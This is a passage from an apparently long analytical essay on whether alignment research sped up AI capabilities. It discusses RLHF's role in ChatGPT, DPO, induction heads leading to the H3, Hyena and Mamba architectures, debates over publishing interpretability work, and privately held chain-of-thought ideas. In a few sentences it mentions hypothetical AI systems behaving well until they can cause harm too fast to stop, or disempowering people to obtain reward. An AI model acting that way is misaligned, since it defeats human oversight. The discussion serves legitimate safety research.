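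ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Ngo understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Its trainers had also written conversations for the model to imitate before the reinforcement learning began.

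### Sparrow and Anthropic's first assistants

DeepMind and Anthropic had similar chatbots by then. DeepMind described Irving's chatbot, Sparrow, in a September 2022 paper about improving the alignment of dialogue agents. People compared Sparrow's answers and tried to make it break rules, such as a ban on giving medical advice. DeepMind never released Sparrow, but Ngo says it was important for the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

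Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, appeared in December 2021 with the stated goal of training an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistants existed yet, so Anthropic was inventing them in order to have something to align. The paper defends the approach by arguing that most earlier alignment research involved very specialised systems, tested a technique on part of the problem or was speculative. It argues that, now that general-purpose models were available, researchers needed a good excuse not to work on the problem directly.

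A second Anthropic paper, in April 2022, applied RLHF to such an assistant. Ngo complains that "harmless" in these papers mostly meant avoiding offensive or politically sensitive statements, which has little to do with AI escaping human control. "Helpful" comes close to describing a good product.

Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of speeding up the AI race. Christiano considers this a good example of how a company should behave. He thinks people who worry about acceleration should object to companies deliberately creating hype, not to safety research that makes products more viable.

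By the end of 2022, three companies had trained chatbots with RLHF, and people who described their work as alignment research were central to all three projects. This is the main reason to credit alignment research for RLHF. The first two tests, person and project, give the same result for RLHF, but they did not for GELU or the scaling laws.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to what companies earned, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder techniques. He thought RLHF would matter more with time, but that other people would certainly have developed it by then. He also made the overhang argument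 that without RLHF, people would underestimate their models for longer and then catch up abruptly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he was very confused by this. As far as he could see, RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it using only supervised learning on good dialogues. Habryka thought this was probably the crux of their disagreement.

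Habryka argued that RLHF can train a model for a much wider range of tasks than supervised training can. He said that good example dialogues for supervised training would have been painful to produce, and that without RLHF it would have been harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which had ruined earlier chatbots. Christiano thought that examples give developers finer control and that OpenAI had surely written some anyway. He believed earlier chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were far weaker. He accepted that supervised training gives worse results, so the two disagreed about how much worse.

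OpenAI had released text-davinci-002, trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with it. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, though the two models may also have differed in their original training data. One commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, whereas ChatGPT immediately seemed to him much better at dialogue.

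According to another commenter, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Some people would call that RLHF too, since human judgements decide what the model learns. A small gap between the two models would then show that reinforcement learning added little, but not that human feedback added little. WebGPT's best version also used human feedback without reinforcement learning. It was trained to imitate human demonstrations, then generated several answers and used a reward model to pick one.

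Ngo thinks Christiano's claim conflicts with a result in OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model with 175 billion. Ngo adds in brackets to the quotation that the larger model had been through supervised training. If he is right, the advantage of RLHF over supervised training outweighed a more than hundredfold difference in size, yet Christiano says supervised training would have done almost as well.

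The sentence Ngo quotes doesn't support that addition. In the summary of the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues identify the larger model as GPT-3, which had not learned to follow instructions. The confusion probably comes from the chart Ngo cites, which uses a supervised model with 175 billion parameters as the baseline. Every other model's score is the share of comparisons it won against that baseline. The small InstructGPT model came out nearly even with it, which is still impressive but is not the clear preference in the headline.

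The chart also contains a fairer test of Christiano's claim, because it includes supervised and RLHF models of the same size. The contractors preferred the RLHF models at every size, so RLHF added something that imitation had not, as it had in the earlier work on summaries. The comparison with plain GPT-3 does little to settle the dispute, since supervised training alone also improved greatly on GPT-3.

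Beth Barnes, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the testing organisation METR, also objected that the hundredfold figure is probably inflated, because OpenAI had trained the model to please the kind of people who then judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly anticipated this by asking contractors who had supplied no training data. Their preferences were similar, so the model probably had not just learned the quirks of particular individuals. But it may still have learned what contractors in general reward when they read quickly, such as a confident tone, which could be worth less to real users.

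Ngo first wrote that the objection did not change his point much. Asked why, he conceded that overfitting could plausibly bring the figure "a long way down". He then said his main claim was about Christiano's reasoning. Shortly before ChatGPT, Christiano had co-written a paper that reported enormous effects from RLHF, but he did not mention it when he assessed RLHF's impact. Ngo thinks Christiano should have addressed the result or explained why it was misleading. This is a fair criticism of the post, but it leaves open how good a supervised ChatGPT would have been.

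**Sydney.** In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that called itself Sydney and sometimes insulted or threatened users. Habryka believed, based on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, that its developers had used the next best method after RLHF. He said the result was not economically viable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Ngo also cites Sydney as evidence that RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant to use. The example is some evidence for this, but nobody in the discussion knew how the developers had trained Sydney. Sydney also ran on a newer model than ChatGPT and searched the web, so RLHF was not the only difference.

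**Later experiments.** Meta produced evidence for both sides in 2023. One team trained a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no human comparisons. Judges found its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 per cent of cases. But the team that built Meta's Llama 2 chatbot reported that reinforcement learning had proved highly effective and saved time and money, although many of its members had expected to prefer supervised training. The team explained that annotators vary in how well they write, but can recognise better answers than they could write themselves.

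Christiano seems right that a chatbot trained by supervised learning alone could have impressed people in 2022. A commenter who agreed with him thought that the main attraction was a free, convenient chat window, and that a model built from imitation and clever prompts would have excited a journalist or investor about as much. But OpenAI would have needed excellent training examples, and the product would have been less reliable. Habryka is probably right that reliability mattered commercially, because a company can't easily sell a chatbot that is sometimes hostile to its users.

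### How much time RLHF cost

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, Christiano thinks someone else would probably have supplied it. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he points out that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models because of GPT-3's success. He concludes that Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good". Christiano thinks that if the industry had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

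Habryka was unimpressed by this example because Schulman was motivated by safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He also pointed out that no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF by the time ChatGPT appeared. This is the same as Ngo's complaint about DeepMind and OpenAI, that the people who would have done the work anyway were mostly other people who worried about AI.

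Google is a partial exception. In 2021 it had a chatbot called LaMDA, which it trained to predict people's ratings of the chatbot's answers. Google used these predictions to filter and rank possible replies, without reinforcement learning. That same year, other Google researchers used supervised training to teach models to follow instructions. Google could have launched something like ChatGPT without RLHF, though it showed little sign of planning to.

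Habryka guessed that ChatGPT would have the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so this would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was happy to accept that figure and estimated that it would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

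Habryka thought the money would do three to five times as much to speed up advanced AI as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by this factor gives roughly three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application.

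These figures date from early 2023, before the investment boom described above. Ngo now calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. If ChatGPT caused even a modest share of the later spending, Christiano's estimate was much too low. But RLHF accounts for only part of ChatGPT's effect. Some of it came from GPT-3.5, the underlying model, and some from OpenAI's decision to let anyone use ChatGPT for free.

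RLHF also did little for what Hendrycks calls general capabilities. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a set of exams in 2023, the model averaged 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after it. InstructGPT did worse on some standard language tests until its developers mixed ordinary text back into the training. Anthropic, however, found that RLHF improved its larger models' results on most tests. The externality looks small by Hendrycks's measure, at least for GPT-4, even though RLHF helped to create one of the most successful products in history. His critics' broader measure, which includes commercial value, fits this case better.

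### What RLHF did for safety

Christiano did not expect RLHF to solve alignment. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He expected simple versions to have problems because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions. A system might also behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He saw reason to develop RLHF because the simplest plausible plans for alignment depend on people judging what AI systems do, and researchers could build better ways of judging on top of RLHF.

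Around 2018, safety researchers had three main proposals for such improvements. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which people break hard questions into easier ones with the help of many copies of a model. Irving proposed debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AIs help people evaluate other AIs. Ngo says this next stage more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and neither got very far. Instead, Anthropic and others handed more of the judging to AI models.

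Marks thinks Christiano's arguments mostly look solid in retrospect and still considers RLHF the right first step. Another researcher has pointed out that people in the field once saw no way to write human values into a reward function, but by 2023, about a decade later, they took it for granted that developers would train advanced AI with something like RLHF. RLHF solved a real problem, though commercial developers might have had to solve it anyway.

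Some safety researchers think RLHF made models more dangerous. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that a model which only predicts text stays close to what people write, and that reinforcement learning removes this reassuring property. Christiano answered that supervised training on examples causes nearly all the changes that critics blame on RLHF. He didn't see why imitating a human demonstrator should be less safe than imitating the internet. He was more worried that an AI selected for high reward might one day disempower people to get it. That risk exists with RLHF, and he wanted researchers to study it.

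A commenter on Ngo's essay doubts that RLHF came from a simple wish for influence, because Christiano and Hilton later left OpenAI for a small organisation that does alignment theory. Ngo replies that the rewards of working at a leading company diminish after a few years, so leaving is compatible with his view. The departures are still some evidence that Christiano and Hilton were sincerely interested in alignment.

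### What later training methods still owe to RLHF

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It follows from the mathematics of RLHF. If the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β), one can turn the equation round and work out the reward from the probabilities:

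r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The formula for preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · ln(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β · ln(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)))

Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. Training on each comparison makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the starting model. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. DPO drops much of RLHF's training process but keeps its data, its model of human preferences and its penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it depends heavily on the earlier work.

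Reinforcement learning on checkable answers owes RLHF much less. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, so no person needs to compare responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training alone had raised a model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek trained that model without a learned reward model because the system might learn to exploit one. The algorithm was a variant of PPO, which was not developed as an alignment project.

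But DeepSeek returned to human preferences for R1, the version it meant people to use. Its final stage of training combined problems that had checkable answers with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. RLHF had also given companies several years of practice at running reinforcement learning on large language models, which probably helped them develop reasoning models, but nobody has measured by how much. Reinforcement learning on text is older than RLHF, though, and mathematics and code offer such convenient rewards that developers would surely have tried them even without RLHF.

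As of 2026, the problem RLHF was meant to solve remains open for tasks that no program can check. Marks's example is asking an AI to investigate an incident and write a report that gives the reader an accurate picture. He wants people to be able to supervise such tasks partly so that AI systems can help with safety research. Ngo expects that grading such tasks could be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He fears that most research on grading them will be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to oversee much more capable ones.

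## Interpretability findings used to design new architectures

The alignment researchers who developed RLHF also helped turn it into products, whereas one group discovered induction heads for the sake of safety and another used the discovery to improve language models. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, and in 2022 they argued that these heads explain much of how language models learn from the text in their prompts. Later in 2022, academics at Stanford used this work to test an alternative to the Transformer, found what it lacked, and designed a new layer called H3 to provide it.

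### What an induction head does

A Transformer contains many attention heads, each of which copies information from the earlier tokens relevant to the current one. Some, called induction heads, complete repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. The model reads "The Dursleys" as four tokens, and after seeing the name once, it predicts the ending much better the next time. The same mechanism causes a mistake at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", where the model expects "Dursley" because that **name** followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

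The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first head adds a record of the previous token to each position, so when B follows A, B's position carries a record of A. When A comes up again, the second head attends to positions whose record matches A, finds B and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, even random tokens, so the model has not just memorised common pairs.

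Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, as induction heads formed. One-layer models cannot form these heads, and they showed no such sudden increase.

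The team then changed the architecture to see whether the jump would move. Each token in an attention head has a key, a list of numbers that the head uses to decide whether the token is relevant. The team replaced the key of token j with a blend of its own key and the previous token's:

σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

Here α is a number that the model learns. The blend lets a single layer do what otherwise takes two. With it, one-layer models did make the jump, and deeper models made it earlier than before.

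Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The team did not run this experiment on large models, so the evidence for those was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal experiment on somewhat larger models, using made-up sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

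The 2022 work was an alignment project by its stated purpose. Olsson and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer models to help researchers address safety problems more systematically and anticipate new ones. They worried that dangerous behaviour might emerge as abruptly as induction heads do. They also thought in-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after processing a long text. Amodei, Kaplan and Olah were co-authors.

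### What state-space models lacked

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token:

x_i = A·x_{i−1} + B·u_i

y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Here u_i is the input at token i, x_i is the summary, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices of learned weights. The computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. By 2022 these models were among the best at audio and time series, but worse than Transformers at language.

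In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why by giving small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a marker appears in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to produce the letter that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and has to answer "2". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS) were earlier state-space models.

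| Model | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5 | 25 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100 | 100 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models were bad at remembering what came after a particular token, and at comparing tokens in different parts of a text. H3 adds both abilities. It computes three weighted sums of the input, Q, K and V, and combines them as

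Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and the two SSMs are state-space models. Suppose a text contains the pair "a 3". SSM_shift delays K by a step, so the layer still has a signal for "a" when "3" arrives, and multiplying that signal by V lets "3" through. SSM_diag stores "3" for the rest of the text. Multiplying by Q releases it only when "a" appears again. The delayed K closely resembles the blended key that Olsson and colleagues had tried.

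The researchers then trained language models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of about 10. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

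H3 nearly matched the Transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat it. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open Transformer of the same size. It also averaged 56.8 per cent on a set of language tests, compared with 54.6 for GPT-Neo and 55.5 for Meta's OPT.

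The hybrid also generated text faster than a Transformer. With 1.3 billion parameters and a prompt of 512 tokens, it generated 1,980 tokens a second against the Transformer's 1,340. With a prompt of 1,536 tokens, it generated 1,240 against 520, or 2.4 times as many. Interpretability didn't produce this speed, which comes from the fixed-size summary that all state-space models have. Nor did it produce H3's fast training on long texts, which comes from FlashConv, an algorithm that arranges the calculations to suit the memory of graphics chips.

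### Hyena

Two months later, a group that included several of the H3 researchers extended the design in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). Hyena alternates multiplications like H3's with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all the preceding text. A small neural network generates the weights, so the model can cover longer text without more parameters. H3 is a special case of Hyena with two such steps.

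Poli and colleagues tested Hyena on harder versions of tests from interpretability research, including the work on induction heads. With sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 per cent on associative recall and H3 scored 0.6 per cent. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2 against a Transformer's 9.1, using about 18 per cent less computing power. Hyena was twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but it was slower on sequences shorter than about 4,000.

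These results come from language models with fewer than a billion parameters. Poli and colleagues report that the GPT-Neo model they used for comparison was trained on 300 billion tokens. The H3 hybrids were trained on 400 billion, so the extra training may explain some of H3's lead over GPT-Neo at the smallest model size.

### From H3 to the hybrids of 2025 and 2026

H3 influenced later models mainly through Mamba, which Tri Dao, a lead author on H3, designed with Albert Gu. In earlier state-space models, A, B and C are the same for every token, so the model cannot keep or discard information depending on the token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) makes B and C depend on the current token. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from artificial tasks, including one they call "induction heads" and credit to Olsson and colleagues. Their network combines H3's design with a standard part of the Transformer.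 A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

Commercial developers have since combined Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, with attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, use mostly Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers (one for every nine Mamba-2 layers in Granite 4.0). Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, uses attention in a quarter of its layers and gated DeltaNet in the rest. Gated DeltaNet's inventors presented it as an improvement on Mamba-2. Hyena's best-known descendant is Evo 2, a 2025 model with 40 billion parameters that was trained on DNA instead of text.

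Some models that companies were using in 2025 can therefore be traced back to induction heads. But the early results suggest that hybrids gained little from the part of H3 that interpretability inspired. H3 beat GSS by 3.0 points of perplexity when neither had attention layers, but by only 0.2 when both had two attention layers. Attention is already good at recall, so a hybrid probably has less need for the abilities that H3 added. Fu and colleagues also credit the idea of a hybrid to Harsh Mehta and colleagues, who had already combined GSS with attention.

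Mamba also drew on much more than induction heads. Its other main test was a version of a copying task from 2016, and the most closely related models that Gu and Dao name include recurrent networks from 2016 and 2017. Outsiders often can't tell whether the most capable models use such layers, because developers rarely publish those models' designs.

### How much H3 owed to alignment research

Fu and colleagues took their tasks from Olsson and colleagues' account of in-context learning, and they write that interpretability research and similar work "have informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages". The induction task was more revealing than associative recall, because GSS scored barely above chance on it. GSS's score of 78 per cent on associative recall looks much less like a fundamental weakness.

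However, associative recall came from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that had nothing to do with alignment. H3's multiplications came from linear attention, an earlier method for reducing the compute attention needs, and resemble the gates in much older recurrent networks. Gu and others had been improving state-space models since 2020, and GSS was already an attempt to use them for language. Fu and colleagues describe their main goal as narrowing the gap with attention in quality and speed, which is ordinary capabilities research.

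Without the work on induction heads, the Stanford group could still have used associative recall to see that state-space models fell short of attention, but they might have taken longer to see how serious the problem was or to find the fix. Several groups were working on the same gap, so the delay would probably have been months rather than years. Alignment research deserves credit for discovering induction heads and for part of the inspiration, but not for the project that turned the discovery into an architecture.

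People on LessWrong disagreed in 2023 about how much H3 should worry them. One view was that H3, which could give models much longer context windows, was a real example of a danger they had discussed mostly in theory. When a sceptic asked for one major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, someone suggested the Hyena architecture, provided its paper's claims proved true.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, and as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models. He said most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow, with a few exceptions such as attention and residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. Because so few advances last, he added, each case is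 weak evidence about the risk, though one that did last could matter a great deal. NVIDIA and IBM later used Mamba-2, which makes his dismissal of H3 less convincing than it was in 2023, though the small gain in hybrids still supports it.

Another participant said that far more papers used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment. He said he knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, which steers a model by adding numbers to its internal activity. He blamed research that explores models in general, because he expected most of the easy discoveries to be about capabilities. He wanted researchers to study models' values instead.

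Others replied that a method for making models more truthful had also come from interpretability research, and that general research may uncover problems nobody knew to look for. One also questioned the assumption that capabilities gain more because they are easier to improve. They argued that another way to improve a model may add little if many already exist, while a workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable.

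### Whether the lack of past examples is reassuring

Partly because of H3, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, examined the question in April 2023. They found that interpreting particular networks had led to very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway. Most progress had come from broad insights and trial and error. But they did not find this very reassuring, because interpretability had not been much use for alignment either, and the field might have been too weak to help anyone. They also warned that a few publications would probably account for most of the effect, so five harmless papers are little evidence that a major sixth would be harmless too.

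If each important interpretability paper had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a large capability gain, 20 such papers would probably produce none (the chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent). Over the next 100 papers, the chance of at least one large gain would be 87 per cent. The risk per paper could also rise as the field improves.

A researcher who signed as Lucius expected that. He thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that performed about as well as GPT-2. People had found existing architectures mostly by guesswork, so he saw little reason to think they were close to the best possible. Anyone with that much understanding could probably improve them enormously. On this view, interpretability cannot become useful for alignment without also becoming useful for capabilities.

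The main reply was that making models perform better is hard even for the many people who try, so research with another aim is unlikely to do so by accident. On this view, interpretability is no more dangerous than proving theorems about machine learning. A critic answered that physicists had studied nuclear fission without trying to build weapons. The defender of interpretability accepted that a specific danger can justify secrecy, as it did for some fission research, but said that a vague feeling that physics might help someone build a bomb cannot.

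This reply seems right that explanations rarely improve models on their own, but it underestimates how readily other people can use them. Olsson and colleagues were not trying to improve performance when they studied induction heads, yet other people were using their work for that purpose within nine months. Still, designing H3 took a second team with years of research on state-space models.

Developers may also look to interpretability for ideas as models grow, because tinkering with architectures becomes more expensive. This would weaken an objection from a commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a 2023 post by Soares. The commenter doubted that interpretability would help capabilities, since most advances apart from scale seemed to come from such tinkering.

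By 2025 there was some evidence that looking inside models can affect how companies build them. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that language models attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean little. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, include a learned term that lets an attention head attend to no tokens. OpenAI compares this term to the effect Xiao's team reported. But Xiao's team wanted to process long texts efficiently, so this was not an alignment project.

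Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors was much closer to alignment. Its researchers identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, and used them during training to keep a model from acquiring those traits. In tests on two small open models, MMLU scores hardly changed, so by Hendrycks's test the method improved safety with almost no externality.

Other recent work has done more to explain induction heads than to improve models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified Transformer grows with the square of the context length. No frontier developer appears to have published a large training gain that it attributes to interpretability. A company would have commercial reasons to keep such a gain secret, so the public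 record is weaker evidence about 2026 than about 2022.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Soares, whose institute already kept much of its research private, supports interpretability research but does not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guesses that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he accepts that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expects that if interpretability ever gets good enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers will have found serious capability improvements first. He would like researchers in different organisations to share their findings and promise not to use them to advance the capabilities frontier.

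James Payor already wanted more restraint in publishing, and he preferred invitation-only workshops to publicity. He admired Anthropic's research on Transformers and was glad to have read it, but thought publishing it had probably done harm. When Neel Nanda, a lead author on the induction-heads paper, replied that such work attracts talented people to interpretability, Payor pointed out that it had also attracted the people who built Hyena.

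Nanda thought interpretability was important but not yet very good, so the field needed to grow, even if that meant recruiting people who were excited about capabilities. He worried about findings that directly help capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example. But he thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse researchers. He argued that if a result is too harmful to publish, the researcher should usually have worked on something else.

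Secrecy also has a practical drawback. A commenter on Soares's post argued that interpretability partly consists of building tools, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily, and did. The merits of this trade-off depend on whether people would use the tools to find dangerous behaviour or mainly to improve performance.

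Findings can also reach capabilities researchers without being published. Anthropic, for example, has a large interpretability team and trains frontier models. One critic guessed that the team was under considerable pressure to produce work that its colleagues would find exciting. Another participant thought the team more likely chose its own research directions, with the company influencing them mainly through hiring and culture, but neither person had direct evidence.

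Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case how to share research. Researchers would widely publish work with little potential to advance capabilities, and first show riskier work to a few trusted people. Stephen Casper, another alignment researcher, noted that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them perform slightly worse, so publishing those techniques should be safe.

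It is hard to say how this rule would have treated the 2022 paper on induction heads. A cautious reviewer in early 2022 might have noticed that the blended key improved in-context learning in small models, but would have had to foresee that this finding would help people working on a different architecture. Withholding it would probably have delayed H3 by some months, and would have kept the finding from the safety researchers it was meant for.

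## Ideas that safety researchers kept private

Some people who worry about AI risk have found ways to make models more capable and chosen not to publicise them. A list of published advances omits these ideas, so it can make the safety community look more eager to speed up AI than it was.

The effect of keeping an idea private depends on what you compare it with. Suppose Anna, the speech researcher from the earlier example, finds a second way to cut training costs and tells nobody. Her silence slowed AI down compared with publishing the idea, but made no difference compared with her having become a dentist instead. People who want credit for restraint are making the comparison with publishing, and their most common example is chain-of-thought prompting.

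### How chain-of-thought prompting works

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few solved problems with the working written out, and the model writes out its own working before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the method famous.

In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the solved example in the prompt gave only a final answer, the model's output was 27. When the example also showed its steps, the model generated the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and its final answer was 9.

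The most striking result was on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. PaLM, then Google's most powerful language model, solved about 18 per cent of them with ordinary prompts and nearly 60 per cent when the prompt contained eight worked examples. This beat a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained specifically for such problems, and PaLM needed no extra training.

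The written steps themselves seem to matter. When the researchers had a model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it more computation but no reasoning, it did about as well as with ordinary prompts. It did no better when it gave its reasoning after the answer. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts, so hardly anyone could have benefited from the method before GPT-3 came out in 2020.

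Wei and colleagues wanted models to reason better, so their work is capabilities research. They also point out that the reasoning steps give people some idea of how a model may have reached its answer. Safety researchers such as Marks now consider this one of the better features of current AI.

### What Janus knew, and what was already public

In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies language models, knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. As he understands it, she did not publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up capabilities.

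Other people had written about the method by then. Users of GPT-3 found it in July 2020, soon after they got access. Many of them were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model failed at most multiplication when they asked for the answer outright, but they could get the right answer by writing a conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

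In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) credit two of these early users. Zachary Robertson had described a dialogue that guided GPT-3 through a mathematical problem step by step. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid had posted similar experiments, including some in which the model checked possible answers one by one. Reynolds and McDonell recommend prompts that make a model break a problem into parts before it gives a verdict. They explain that GPT-3 has trouble predicting text when a human writer would have done a lot of silent thinking between words, and that writing the thinking down partly solves this.

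Their paper came out in February 2021. Late that year, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", which made them much better at tasks such as adding long numbers and working out what a program would do. Wei and colleagues followed in January 2022 and cited both papers.

Janus therefore could not have kept the method secret. At most she chose not to publicize it, and Ngo claims only that. Her choice could still have mattered, because an idea that enthusiasts share on blogs and Twitter may have little influence on what a large company does next.

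A commenter on *What just happened?* recalls being one of the main people who pressed EleutherAI, the group that built GPT-Neo, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting widely. The commenter now doubts that this made any difference, might not do it again, and tells Ngo that the episode is not great evidence for his position.

### How long one person's silence delays an idea

If several people are likely to discover an idea independently, one person's silence delays it only until the next discoverer publishes. If discoverers come along at random, once every six months on average, one who keeps quiet delays the idea by six months on average, and two in a row by a year. A long delay requires almost everyone who finds the idea to keep quiet, including people who see no reason to.

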